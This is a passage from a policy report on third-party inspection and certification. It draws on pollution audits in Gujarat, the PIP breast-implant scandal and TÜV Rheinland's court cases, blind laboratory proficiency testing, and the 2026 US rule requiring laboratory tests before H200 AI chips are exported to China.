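Under client payment, the inspected party hires and pays the inspector. This arrangement saves the government money, and private firms can expand when demand grows. Customers who can go elsewhere also push inspectors to work quickly. Pierce and Snyder counted 27 American states that licensed multiple private firms to test cars and only 11 that relied on state-run stations.

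The argument about capacity holds up well in New York, where private garages tested about seven million cars a year. In Gujarat, the Board had some 20,000 plants to regulate and too few staff, but much of the auditors' apparent capacity was fictitious because they were selling reports without doing all the work. In both years of the new system, more auditors applied than it needed, and plants filed reports about as often as before.

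Neither study measured speed, where client payment may have an advantage. A company can start work at once with an auditor who already knows its business, while a randomly assigned auditor has to learn it first. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when learning the business takes a lot of effort. Longer assignments would also make sense for testing AI models, since a tester who is new to a developer's systems may fail to elicit what a model can do.

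The budget argument is weaker, because the inspected party can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. Plants in Gujarat have paid for their own audits since 2015, with auditors assigned by software. AI developers could likewise pay a set fee into a common pool that someone else uses to hire the testers. The government or another independent body would still have to organise back-checks, which Gujarat never managed to do outside the experiment.

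In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly. Preshipment inspection is arguably such a market, since the importing government usually hired the inspection firm. Pakistan's experience suggests that taking the choice away from the inspected party is not always enough, because whoever chooses instead may take bribes. Choosing the firm by random draw makes bribery harder, provided that someone checks the draw.

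## Breast implants and accredited laboratories: who checks the certifier

In Gujarat, engineering colleges checked the pollution auditors by repeating some of their measurements. Few laboratories and certifiers face that kind of check. Customers rely instead on accreditation as evidence that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. European law similarly required the firms that certify medical devices to be approved, but a French company still filled breast implants with unapproved silicone for more than seven years.

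### Above the laboratory

Suppose the German factory wants to show that its water pumps meet a safety standard. A laboratory tests a pump, and a certifier reviews the results and issues a certificate. An accreditation body assesses both the laboratory and the certifier. Accreditation bodies from other countries assess that body in turn, through peer evaluation, so that each country can trust the others' test reports. Each EU country can have only one national accreditation body, which is not allowed to make a profit or compete with the organisations it assesses.

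A separate international standard applies at each level.

| Standard | Who must meet it | Competence | Impartiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Show that methods work, estimate the uncertainty of measurements, compare results with other laboratories where possible | Keep looking for risks to impartiality and resist commercial pressure |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Define what staff must know for each task and check that they know it | Do not make or sell the certified products or advise clients; leave the final decision to someone who took no part in the evaluation |
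| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Use qualified assessors, who watch some of the work and return at least every two years | Do not test, certify or offer consultancy |

These standards all let a manufacturer choose and pay its own laboratory or certifier, and they treat the fee as a risk to manage. Accreditation bodies also charge the organisations they assess. Their assessors mainly check procedures, records and staff. They watch some tests but seldom repeat them, so accreditation is better evidence that a laboratory can measure accurately than that it usually does.

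Peer evaluators work for accreditation bodies that will face evaluation themselves, so they have some reason to be lenient with colleagues. They also have a reason to be strict, because one lax accreditor makes everybody's certificates less credible.

For riskier products, the EU also requires makers to use a notified body, which is a certifier that a national government has designated and reported to the European Commission. Designation gives the certifier a legal power that accreditation, as a finding of competence, does not. The maker of a high-risk medical device cannot put the CE mark on it or sell it in the EU without a notified body's certificate. A government may accept accreditation as evidence of competence when it designates a certifier, but for medical devices a national authority makes its own assessment.

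The directive that applied to breast implants at the time required notified bodies to be independent, employ enough scientific staff and carry liability insurance. It also let the manufacturer choose which notified body to apply to, as the Court of Justice of the European Union notes in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017).

### What TÜV Rheinland checked

The French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification group. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV examined the design file for PIP's silicone implants and certified the design in March 2004. The file named a gel made by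 Nusil, an American supplier. But since October 2002 PIP had been using a different gel, which the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin describes as home-made and cheap.

TÜV may well have been right about the design in the file, but its certificates were a false pass for the implants that surgeons were putting into patients. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland maintains that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test final products. Similarly, the Oil-for-Food inspectors could count every pump correctly and still miss the kickback.

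TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, 13 checks from October 1997 to January 2010 found no breach of the rules. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, and somebody at the company removed purchases of it from the computerised purchasing records.

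However, PIP did not falsify its records of Nusil gel, which revealed the fraud. Its purchases dropped sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none. That year it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain Nusil gel, as many as in the three previous years together. At around 300 grams each, they would have needed six tonnes of gel. As with the bypassed declarations in Madagascar, an auditor could have found the discrepancy without a laboratory, by comparing two lists (purchases and production) or by asking Nusil how much it had delivered. An inspector of AI chips could similarly compare the number a factory made with the numbers tested, sold and exported.

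TÜV told the French court that this comparison was harder than it sounds, because PIP bought many materials, including other Nusil silicones, for several kinds of implant, and an auditor would have had to allow for old stock and cancelled orders. The objection is fair for an ordinary year but weak for 2004, because the old stock would have had to cover as much production as the three previous years combined.

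The courts also had different accounts of what TÜV had looked at. The German proceedings assumed that it never inspected PIP's business records. In the French criminal investigation, TÜV's auditors said that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit, and the French courts found that they had checked the purchasing department between 2004 and 2009. Perhaps the auditors confirmed that orders followed the approved procedure but never added up the quantities ordered.

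### Surgeons, a tip-off and some drums

The French regulator, AFSSAPS, inspected PIP in June 2001. It found many discrepancies but accepted the company's explanations, and samples passed its tests. PIP changed the gel sixteen months later. AFSSAPS did not inspect PIP again until 2010, according to its *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company*, which France's health minister requested after the scandal. TÜV did not forward its annual reports to AFSSAPS, so between the inspections the agency depended on reports of medical problems.

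Health professionals sent in 8 reports about PIP implants in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009. One surgeon wrote repeatedly and received no reply. The Department of Health's *Poly Implant Prostheses (PIP) Breast Implants* says that the British regulator noticed more ruptures in 2008 and raised them with PIP and the notified body. But on the reported figures, PIP's implants did not look much worse than other brands.

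Those figures were badly incomplete. In the 21 months after France banned the implants, AFSSAPS received 11 times as many reports as in the previous nine years, and many of them concerned ruptures from 2008 and 2009. A regulator that relies on complaints about a certified product may therefore miss problems that people do not know they should report.

At the end of 2009, after the surgeon's warnings and a tip-off, AFSSAPS summoned the company and found some of its answers inconsistent. It sent inspectors to the factory from 16 to 18 March 2010. One of them told Le Quotidien du Médecin that he came across suspicious drums by chance on the second day. The suspension order (AFSSAPS, 2010) states that on the third day the chairman of PIP's supervisory board confirmed in writing that the gel was not the one in the design file.

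AFSSAPS and the French courts disagreed about whether an unannounced visit would have caught PIP earlier. AFSSAPS saw "no obvious reason" to think so, because the fraud was elaborate. The courts found that a surprise visit would necessarily have uncovered it, since employees hid the gel only when they had warning. The courts' view seems more persuasive, because AFSSAPS was explaining why it had not inspected PIP for almost nine years, and its own inspectors found the drums within two days at a company that already knew it was under suspicion. But the courts' "necessarily" is too strong if the discovery was partly luck.

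The EU's scientific committee on emerging health risks, SCENIHR (2013), estimated that about 400,000 women worldwide received PIP's implants. Some 40,000 of them were in Britain and 30,000 in France. ANSM (2013), the agency that replaced AFSSAPS, reported that by December 2012, 14,990 women in France had had their implants removed and 5,048 had suffered at least one implant failure.

SCENIHR's *Safety of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) Silicone Breast Implants (2013 update)* (2014) confirmed that PIP's implants ruptured far more often than other brands. It found no reliable evidence that they were more dangerous than other implants once ruptured, and no good medical reason to remove intact ones routinely. French authorities had recommended removal as a precaution. The implants thus seem to have been less toxic than patients feared, though many women still had an extra operation because of the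 fraud.

### The certifier in court

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the wrong gel if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Two German courts rejected her claim, the second partly because it saw certification as a service to the manufacturer rather than a protection for patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the directive required.

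In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in case C-219/15 that notified bodies had no general obligation to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But when a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court also held that certification existed to protect patients, but whether a patient could claim damages from a careless certifier depended on national law.

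In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found in 2015 that it had done nothing wrong. The Cour de cassation quashed that ruling in October 2018. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), the judges relied on a statement that auditors had checked PIP's raw-material records, and concluded that TÜV should have investigated further.

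In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence ruled against TÜV in a second group of cases. Its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that the court admitted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 whose papers did not prove that they had the certified model. The court awarded each successful claimant a provisional €3,000 for anxiety, about €40 million in all. Three months later the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also held TÜV and its French subsidiary liable, but only for a limited period, and awarded a provisional €3,000 or €6,000 to each patient whose claim it accepted.

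In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in the Aix case but overturned the award and sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon. The Aix judges had held TÜV liable for implants sold since April 2001, although PIP did not switch gels until late 2002 and TÜV's auditors could not have noticed the missing purchases until November 2004. The Cour de cassation accepted in two further rulings in 2024 that the certifier could be liable, according to a lawyers' guide by Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

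Criminal courts meanwhile treated TÜV as one of PIP's victims. AFP's *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018) reports that PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud. The two sets of rulings are compatible, because a certifier can be both deceived and careless.

In the formula for honest reporting, liability to patients raises L, the certifier's loss if somebody catches a false pass. This is useful because PIP had no reason to punish TÜV for missing its fraud. But delay weakens the incentive, and more than 18 years passed between the audit of November 2004 and the ruling that confirmed TÜV's fault. Compulsory insurance helps to ensure that victims receive compensation, but it also weakens the incentive by spreading the certifier's loss.

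If a certifier must investigate only once it has evidence of a problem, one that examines less will find less evidence and so have less duty to investigate. The French judges could blame TÜV partly because its auditors said they had checked the purchasing records, and an auditor who had never opened them might have been easier to defend.

### Fewer notified bodies, longer queues

The EU's reforms largely close that gap. In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits at least once every three years and test recently produced samples. That year the EU also began requiring experts from the Commission and other member states to take part when a national government assessed a notified body for medical devices, a process it calls joint assessment.

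The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied since May 2021, made surprise audits compulsory, though only once every five years. Auditors must test samples or confirm that the manufacturer has done so. For the highest-risk devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials match the number of finished products. Had TÜV done that in 2004, it would have found six tonnes of gel unaccounted for.

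Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. The reforms mainly raise q, the chance of catching a false pass, by improving audits of manufacturers and including foreign experts in the assessment of certifiers. They hardly change B, the certifier's gain from being lenient.

About 80 notified bodies certified medical devices when the scandal broke, and fewer than 60 remained by the late 2010s. All of them then had to reapply under the new regulation. Only about 20 had succeeded when it took effect in 2021, and about 50 by 2025.

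The shortage caused long delays. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,000 applications under the new regulation and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates, according to the Commission. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. To keep devices on the market, in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. Many devices that the stricter rules were supposed to cover therefore stayed on sale under the old ones.

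It is harder to say whether certificates became more reliable. Some weak certifiers probably left, but competent ones may also have left because the work no longer paid, so the number that remain doesn't settle the question. Economists studying pollution audits in Gujarat could answer it for those audits because they measured the same chimneys twice.

### When laboratories know they are being tested

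Accreditation bodies have one direct check on accuracy, the proficiency test, in which several laboratories measure the same sample. Most of these tests are open, meaning the laboratory knows which sample is the test. In a blind test, the sample is disguised as ordinary work.

*Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) compared open and blind tests at up to 42 certified American laboratories. Each laboratory received portions of the same blood samples twice, once openly and once disguised as a patient's. A result was acceptable if it fell within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10 percent of the target, whichever was larger. The laboratories got 4.5 percent of the open samples wrong and 17.7 percent of the blind ones. A regulator who saw only the open results would have underestimated the error rate on samples that appeared routine by a factor of nearly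 four.

In the first phase of the study, 13 of 22 laboratories did significantly worse on the blind samples. Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60 percent of laboratories took special care with samples they recognised, but that in most cases the difference was too small to matter clinically. That conclusion is less reassuring about the seven laboratories that passed the open test but fell below the 80 percent pass mark on the blind samples.

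An earlier study, *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly, 1999), compared the results of 188 New York laboratories on open tests with how 88 of them had identified fungi from real patients. Error rates were similar for *Candida albicans*, a very common yeast, but significantly higher in routine work for several other common fungi. This comparison is harder to interpret because the open tests used ideal specimens grown in the best conditions, so some of the difference may come from easier samples rather than extra care on the tests.

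Laboratories can improve their scores on an open test without cheating. For example, they can measure the test sample several times and report the average, even though they would measure a customer's sample only once. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* also mentions anecdotal evidence that some laboratories stop other work and recalibrate their instruments when a test arrives.

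Client payment is also a problem when the laboratories themselves are checked, because they are the test providers' customers. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that accredited forensic laboratories must take proficiency tests, most of which are open. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that firearms examiners usually made errors on 1 percent or less of the tests sold by a leading provider, Collaborative Testing Services. The company's president had acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier.

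In 2023 the company sent out a harder test. Examiners received bullets from a known gun and had to decide whether four others came from it, and none of them did. One of the four was easy because it came from a different type of gun. On the other three, examiners wrongly declared a match 19 percent of the time. They answered "inconclusive" almost half the time, and the company scored those answers as correct. Without those answers, the error rate is more than a third.

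The examiners knew this was a test, so knowing about a test does not guarantee a good result if the test is difficult. The 19 percent figure is not the error rate in real investigations, because some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet must match, and bullets from the same gun carried clearer marks in some test kits than in others. The usual 1 percent is no better as an estimate, because nobody has shown that the easy tests resemble real cases either.

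Blinding also matters when a second examiner checks the first examiner's work. Scurich and Albright found only one study of this in firearms work. In that study, the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. The true answers were unknown, so the blind examiners may not have been more accurate, but they were more independent. Anyone who organises back-checks should therefore not tell the second team the original result.

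Blind tests take more work because somebody has to produce convincing samples, packaging and paperwork, but they are feasible. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a forensic centre in Houston slips invented cases into the normal workload of sections from toxicology to digital evidence.

A government could do the same to a laboratory that tests AI chips, by submitting a chip of known speed through an ordinary exporter. Testers of AI models would be harder to fool, because there are few frontier models and a tester would probably recognise a planted one. A test the tester knows about would still be worth having, but it would measure the tester's best work rather than its usual work.

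### Owners and clients

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires phones, routers and other radio equipment to be tested before sale. In May 2025 it adopted rules against what it called "bad labs". It no longer recognises any laboratory, certifier or accreditation body owned, controlled or directed by certain foreign governments or companies on US national security lists. A 10 percent stake is enough to disqualify one. The FCC estimated that laboratories in China tested about three-quarters of the electronics sold in the United States. In September 2025 it began to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled.

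The rules address a real danger, since a hostile government could order a laboratory it controls to pass a compromised router. But manufacturers still choose and pay the laboratories that remain eligible. An American-owned laboratory that gets half its income from one router company has a strong reason to please that company. TÜV Rheinland was a German firm certifying a French company, PIP, and its failure there had nothing to do with a hostile owner. For AI chips, a government may need protection from both hostile owners and commercial pressure, and an ownership rule addresses only the first.

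## Nvidia's H200: laboratory tests before chips go to China

Since 15 January 2026, the United States has been willing to license the export of some powerful AI chips to China if a laboratory tests them first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, set the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule is the closest counterpart in AI to preshipment inspection, but here the exporting country's government wants the check, and it wants to know how powerful the chips are rather than their price.

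Until January, BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence to send such chips to China. It now decides case by case if a chip falls below two performance limits and was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Nvidia makes better chips than the H200, but the H200 is a big improvement for Chinese buyers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best Nvidia chip they could legally buy.

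### From application to certificate

The exporter first declares the chip's specifications to BIS. It must also show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and that it will send China no more than half the computing power it has shipped to American customers in the same product. BIS and other agencies can then approve the licence before anyone has tested a chip, as long as the exporter promises to submit a test certificate before shipping. A laboratory in the United States tests the chips and gives the certificate to the exporter, who passes it to BIS.

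The laboratory has to confirm that four figures are no higher than the exporter declared:

- total processing performance (TPP), the chip's computing power;
- total memory bandwidth, which is how fast the chip can move data to and from its memory;
- interconnect bandwidth, which is how fast it can exchange data with other chips, and matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once;
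- the amount of memory packaged with the processor.

The exporter must also declare the chip's peak power consumption, but the laboratory does not have to confirm that.

TPP is simple to calculate:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

According to the hardware site 3dtested, the H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832, against a limit of 21,000. Multiplying by the bit length puts operations of different sizes on one scale, so a chip that did twice as many 8-bit operations per second would have the same TPP. The H200's memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, against a limit of 6,500. Both figures are about a quarter below their limits, so a laboratory would have to overestimate one of them by about a third to put the chip over.

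Confirming that a chip is no faster than declared takes more care. TPP is a theoretical maximum, and real programs usually run below it, so a speed test will tend to understate a chip's TPP and make the chip look compliant. If a manufacturer used software to slow down a more powerful chip, the laboratory would measure the reduced speed, and a buyer who removed the software limit would have a better chip than the certificate described. This resembles elicitation in AI models but is much milder, because engineers can identify the processor and look up its expected performance. The rule partly addresses the problem by requiring exporters to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, but it does not prescribe a test method.

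The rule's best protection against a false specification may be that the H200 is already on sale in America, where thousands of customers and any rival of Nvidia's can measure it. They can't check whether the chips shipped to China are the same as those sold in America, so that check is the useful part of the laboratory's job.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement two days earlier, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), promised independent testing of each product's "performance and security". The rule, however, refers to the chip's "technical capabilities and functions". "Functions" could be read to include security features, but every measurement the rule lists concerns performance. Its security provisions cover physical security at the buyer's data centre and the buyer's screening of its own customers, neither of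 which the laboratory examines. A certificate under this rule is therefore no evidence that a chip is free of hidden weaknesses.

### Who picks the laboratory

The exporter chooses the laboratory and reports its name and address to BIS. The rule mentions the laboratory's fees but doesn't specify who pays them. Presumably the exporter does.

The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, and no company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. The laboratory may have no financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the transaction, which goes further than the ownership test for laboratories that check phones and routers. Its fee must be its only benefit from the export.

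That is a large exception. BIS argues that laboratories free of ties to manufacturers "provide unbiased assessments", but in Gujarat the same audit firms were more lenient with plants that chose and paid them. A chip laboratory could face even more pressure, because Gujarat's auditors had hundreds of possible clients, while a laboratory that displeased Nvidia might lose most of its business under this rule.

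On the other hand, Nvidia has less reason to lie about a chip than a factory has to lie about its smoke. It publishes the H200's specifications and sells the chip around the world. The obvious fraud would be to pass off a more advanced chip as an H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that in October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $0.9 million) for a server with eight H200s and more than 20 million yuan for one with chips from Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation. A swap might bring in an extra $2 million per server. But smugglers have easier routes to China than one that passes through an American laboratory, so the test mostly guards a route that few of them would use.

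BIS can revoke a laboratory's status "at any time and for any reason". The exporter then loses access to the case-by-case policy until it names another qualified laboratory. This power to revoke makes L large in the condition for honest reporting, q × L > B, because a laboratory could lose all its work under the rule without BIS having to prove fault. It doesn't raise q, the chance of catching a false pass. A department eager for exports to go ahead could also use it to drop a laboratory for being too strict.

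The rule omits several familiar safeguards. The laboratory does not need accreditation, so nobody has to confirm beforehand that its methods work or that it can estimate its own errors. BIS judges its competence, but the rule does not explain how. No second laboratory has to repeat any of the measurements. BIS does promise to "routinely confirm" what exporters certify, by any method it considers appropriate. That would allow back-checks, which would be easy to arrange for chips, but it does not require them.

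The certificate reaches BIS through the exporter, and the rule does not require laboratories to report failed tests to the government. An exporter that got an unwelcome result could try a second laboratory and name only that one on its application. Requiring laboratories to send every result directly to BIS would close this gap at almost no cost. BIS issued the final rule without first asking for public comments, so outsiders had no formal chance to suggest this.

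### How many chips to test

A laboratory must review every shipment, but BIS explains in its introduction to the rule that the laboratory can do this by testing a representative sample that it selects. This choice makes sense, since an exporter with something to hide would offer only its good chips. But BIS doesn't specify the sample size, which heavily affects how much the certificate is worth.

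If a share p of the chips is out of specification, the chance that a random sample of n chips contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of the chips are out of specification, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. A sample of 300 raises that to 95 percent.

| Share of chips out of specification | Chance of finding one in 100 | Chance of finding one in 300 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
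|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

A sample of 300 is about as informative for a shipment of 150,000 chips as for one of 10,000, so testing a fixed percentage would be a poor rule. A 1 percent rule would require testing 1,500 chips in a shipment of 150,000, far more than necessary, but only ten in a shipment of 1,000, which would miss a problem affecting 1 percent of the chips nine times out of ten. An exporter could exploit that by splitting its orders, as Philippine importers did.

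Samples of a few hundred chips would probably be enough for BIS's purposes. They would often miss a problem affecting one chip in a thousand, but that is only 150 chips in an order of 150,000, and a developer needs thousands to train a large model.

All of this assumes that the laboratory samples the whole shipment and that the chips it tested are the ones that leave. Many preshipment inspection programmes required a seal on the container. The chip rule does not require a seal, or a list of serial numbers that someone could check against the chips on arrival.

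### Twenty-five percent

Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a laboratory there could test them without sending them across the Pacific and back. Tang and Tran explain that one reason for using an American laboratory instead is that it lets the United States charge a 25 percent tariff on the chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) gives the same explanation and traces the arrangement to a deal between President Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this tariff is an import duty because it is charged when the chips enter the country.

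The rule does not mention the tariff, but two of its provisions mean that chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States to qualify for the case-by-case policy. The chips must be tested inside US customs territory, and they must be exported from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence for chips going straight from Taiwan to China.

Governments hired preshipment inspectors to help them collect duty on imports. With the H200, the inspection itself brings the chips into the country that collects the duty, though they will be used elsewhere. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the 25 percent tariff applied to the full price, it came to $600 million.

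A government that earns money from shipments has a reason to avoid delaying them. Anyone who sets a limit on computing power should still want someone to measure it, so the tariff doesn't make the test a pretext. But it might help explain why the rule specifies exactly where the laboratory must be while leaving the test method vague.

### Few deliveries, and then a halt

For months there were almost no chips to test. On 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official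 says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

The first sizeable deliveries came in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which draws on the Financial Times, put them at roughly 10,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026), the deliveries made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue.

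The main obstacle seems to have been China's government, rather than the laboratory test or BIS. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and its planning agency had to approve each purchase of H200s. The agency told buyers to keep most of their allowance off the mainland, preferably in Hong Kong. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were there by early November.

Most of those chips were probably still unsold. If they had all been part of the $2.4 billion in sales, Nvidia would have charged only $4,000 each. An eight-chip server cost roughly $300,000 in mainland China a year earlier, or about $38,000 per chip.

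US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so if the stockpiled chips travelled under the January rule, a laboratory must have certified every shipment of them. Exporters have to give BIS the name of each laboratory, but neither BIS nor Nvidia appears to have named one publicly, whereas the inspectors in preshipment inspection were publicly known. Neither appears to have published any test results either, so outsiders can't tell how many chips the laboratories tested, how they tested them, or whether any failed.

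The Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200 and comply with export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. This is a legal form of displacement, though Beijing's restrictions on the H200 are a likelier cause than a laboratory test.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no plans to resume. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Her announcement came a day after the US government issued new export rules. The January test requirement may have been in serious use for only a few months, with no public record of how it went.

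### Empty offices

A laboratory can determine what a chip can do, but not who will use it. This is a serious gap for the H200 because the US government has already decided that a chip this powerful may go to China. The main remaining danger is that the Chinese military or a blacklisted company will get it.

The rule relies on paperwork for that. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military use and describes the buyer's security. It must obtain the buyer's procedures for screening customers and a list of the people in China and seven other places who will use the chips remotely. A buyer that rents out computing power must also agree not to pass models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. Most of this information comes from the buyer, who has the most reason to distort it.

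Times of AI's *NYT: U.S. Cleared Nvidia H200s for Chinese Firms With Empty Offices* (2026) summarises what New York Times reporters found when they visited one of the approved companies in November. The Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix, a company founded 17 months earlier, to assemble H200s into servers. Its listed address on the edge of Beijing was an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling, and the building's managers had no record of the company. Chinese corporate records linked two of its main owners to Wise Road, a private equity firm the department had blacklisted in 2024. In September the newspaper had found an apparently unused office at another approved company, Maginfra, which analysts link to the blacklisted server maker Inspur.

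An empty office does not prove that anyone diverted a chip, because New Matrix may work somewhere else and many companies register addresses they barely use. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front, but that is their opinion, not a government finding. BIS replied that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. It said it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Nvidia said it would make no sense for China's military to depend on American technology.

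Those replies do not explain how a reviewer missed what a reporter could find by visiting the building and reading the company's records. The UN made a similar mistake when it hired Cotecna.

Haste may have contributed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. The sources are anonymous, and an official can want faster decisions without wanting careless ones. But if the account is right, the head of the authority that was supposed to act on exporters' certificates was pressing it to approve sales, and more accurate laboratory tests would not have removed that pressure.

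On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that are normally confidential. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) puts the requests at 3.4 million chips and the approvals at more than 879,000. It also states that Nvidia asked to use intermediaries that were possible fronts for smuggling, but does not say there whether BIS agreed. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and the carmaker BYD.

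This may be less serious than it looks. The Pentagon listed some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. The January rule bars military users as export law defines them, and a company can be on the Pentagon's list without meeting that definition. Still, the two departments seem to have reached different views of the same customers, and no one could determine which was right from a certificate of the chip's memory bandwidth.

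### Checking where the chips are

Even an honest answer about the buyer can go out of date. Tang and Tran point out that chips can change hands after import, that shell companies can hide who benefits, and that China deliberately blurs the distinction between civilian and military technology. American officials have little power to inspect a data centre in China. Proposals to address this problem would therefore get information from the chip itself.

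The most discussed proposal is location verification. In a typical design, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem nearer only if someone has copied or moved the key.

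This could expose some smuggling. Shanghai is about 3,700 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip that a Malaysian company had bought and secretly sent to Shanghai would need at least 37 milliseconds to respond to a server in Kuala Lumpur. Officials who saw that delay could ask the Malaysian company where its chip was. Tang and Tran's working group of specialists saw this as the main value of the method. A small enforcement staff could use it to decide which chips to investigate first, including any that stopped responding, although it would not prevent diversion.

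The group said early versions would be precise to within a few hundred miles. Near a border, an error that large could raise false alarms about honest owners or miss chips that had crossed. It would be too large to show whether a chip had moved from Hong Kong to neighboring Shenzhen.

Location checks have two bigger drawbacks for the H200. First, Nvidia has written software that can report which country a chip is in, but in early 2026 it appeared to work only on Blackwell chips, and the H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation. Second, location checks suit chips that must stay out of China much better than chips that BIS has allowed in. If Baidu's H200s moved across Beijing to a military laboratory, a location check would still show them in the right country.

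The House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced the Chip Security Act. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, presented the bill as a way to keep exported chips away from the Chinese military.

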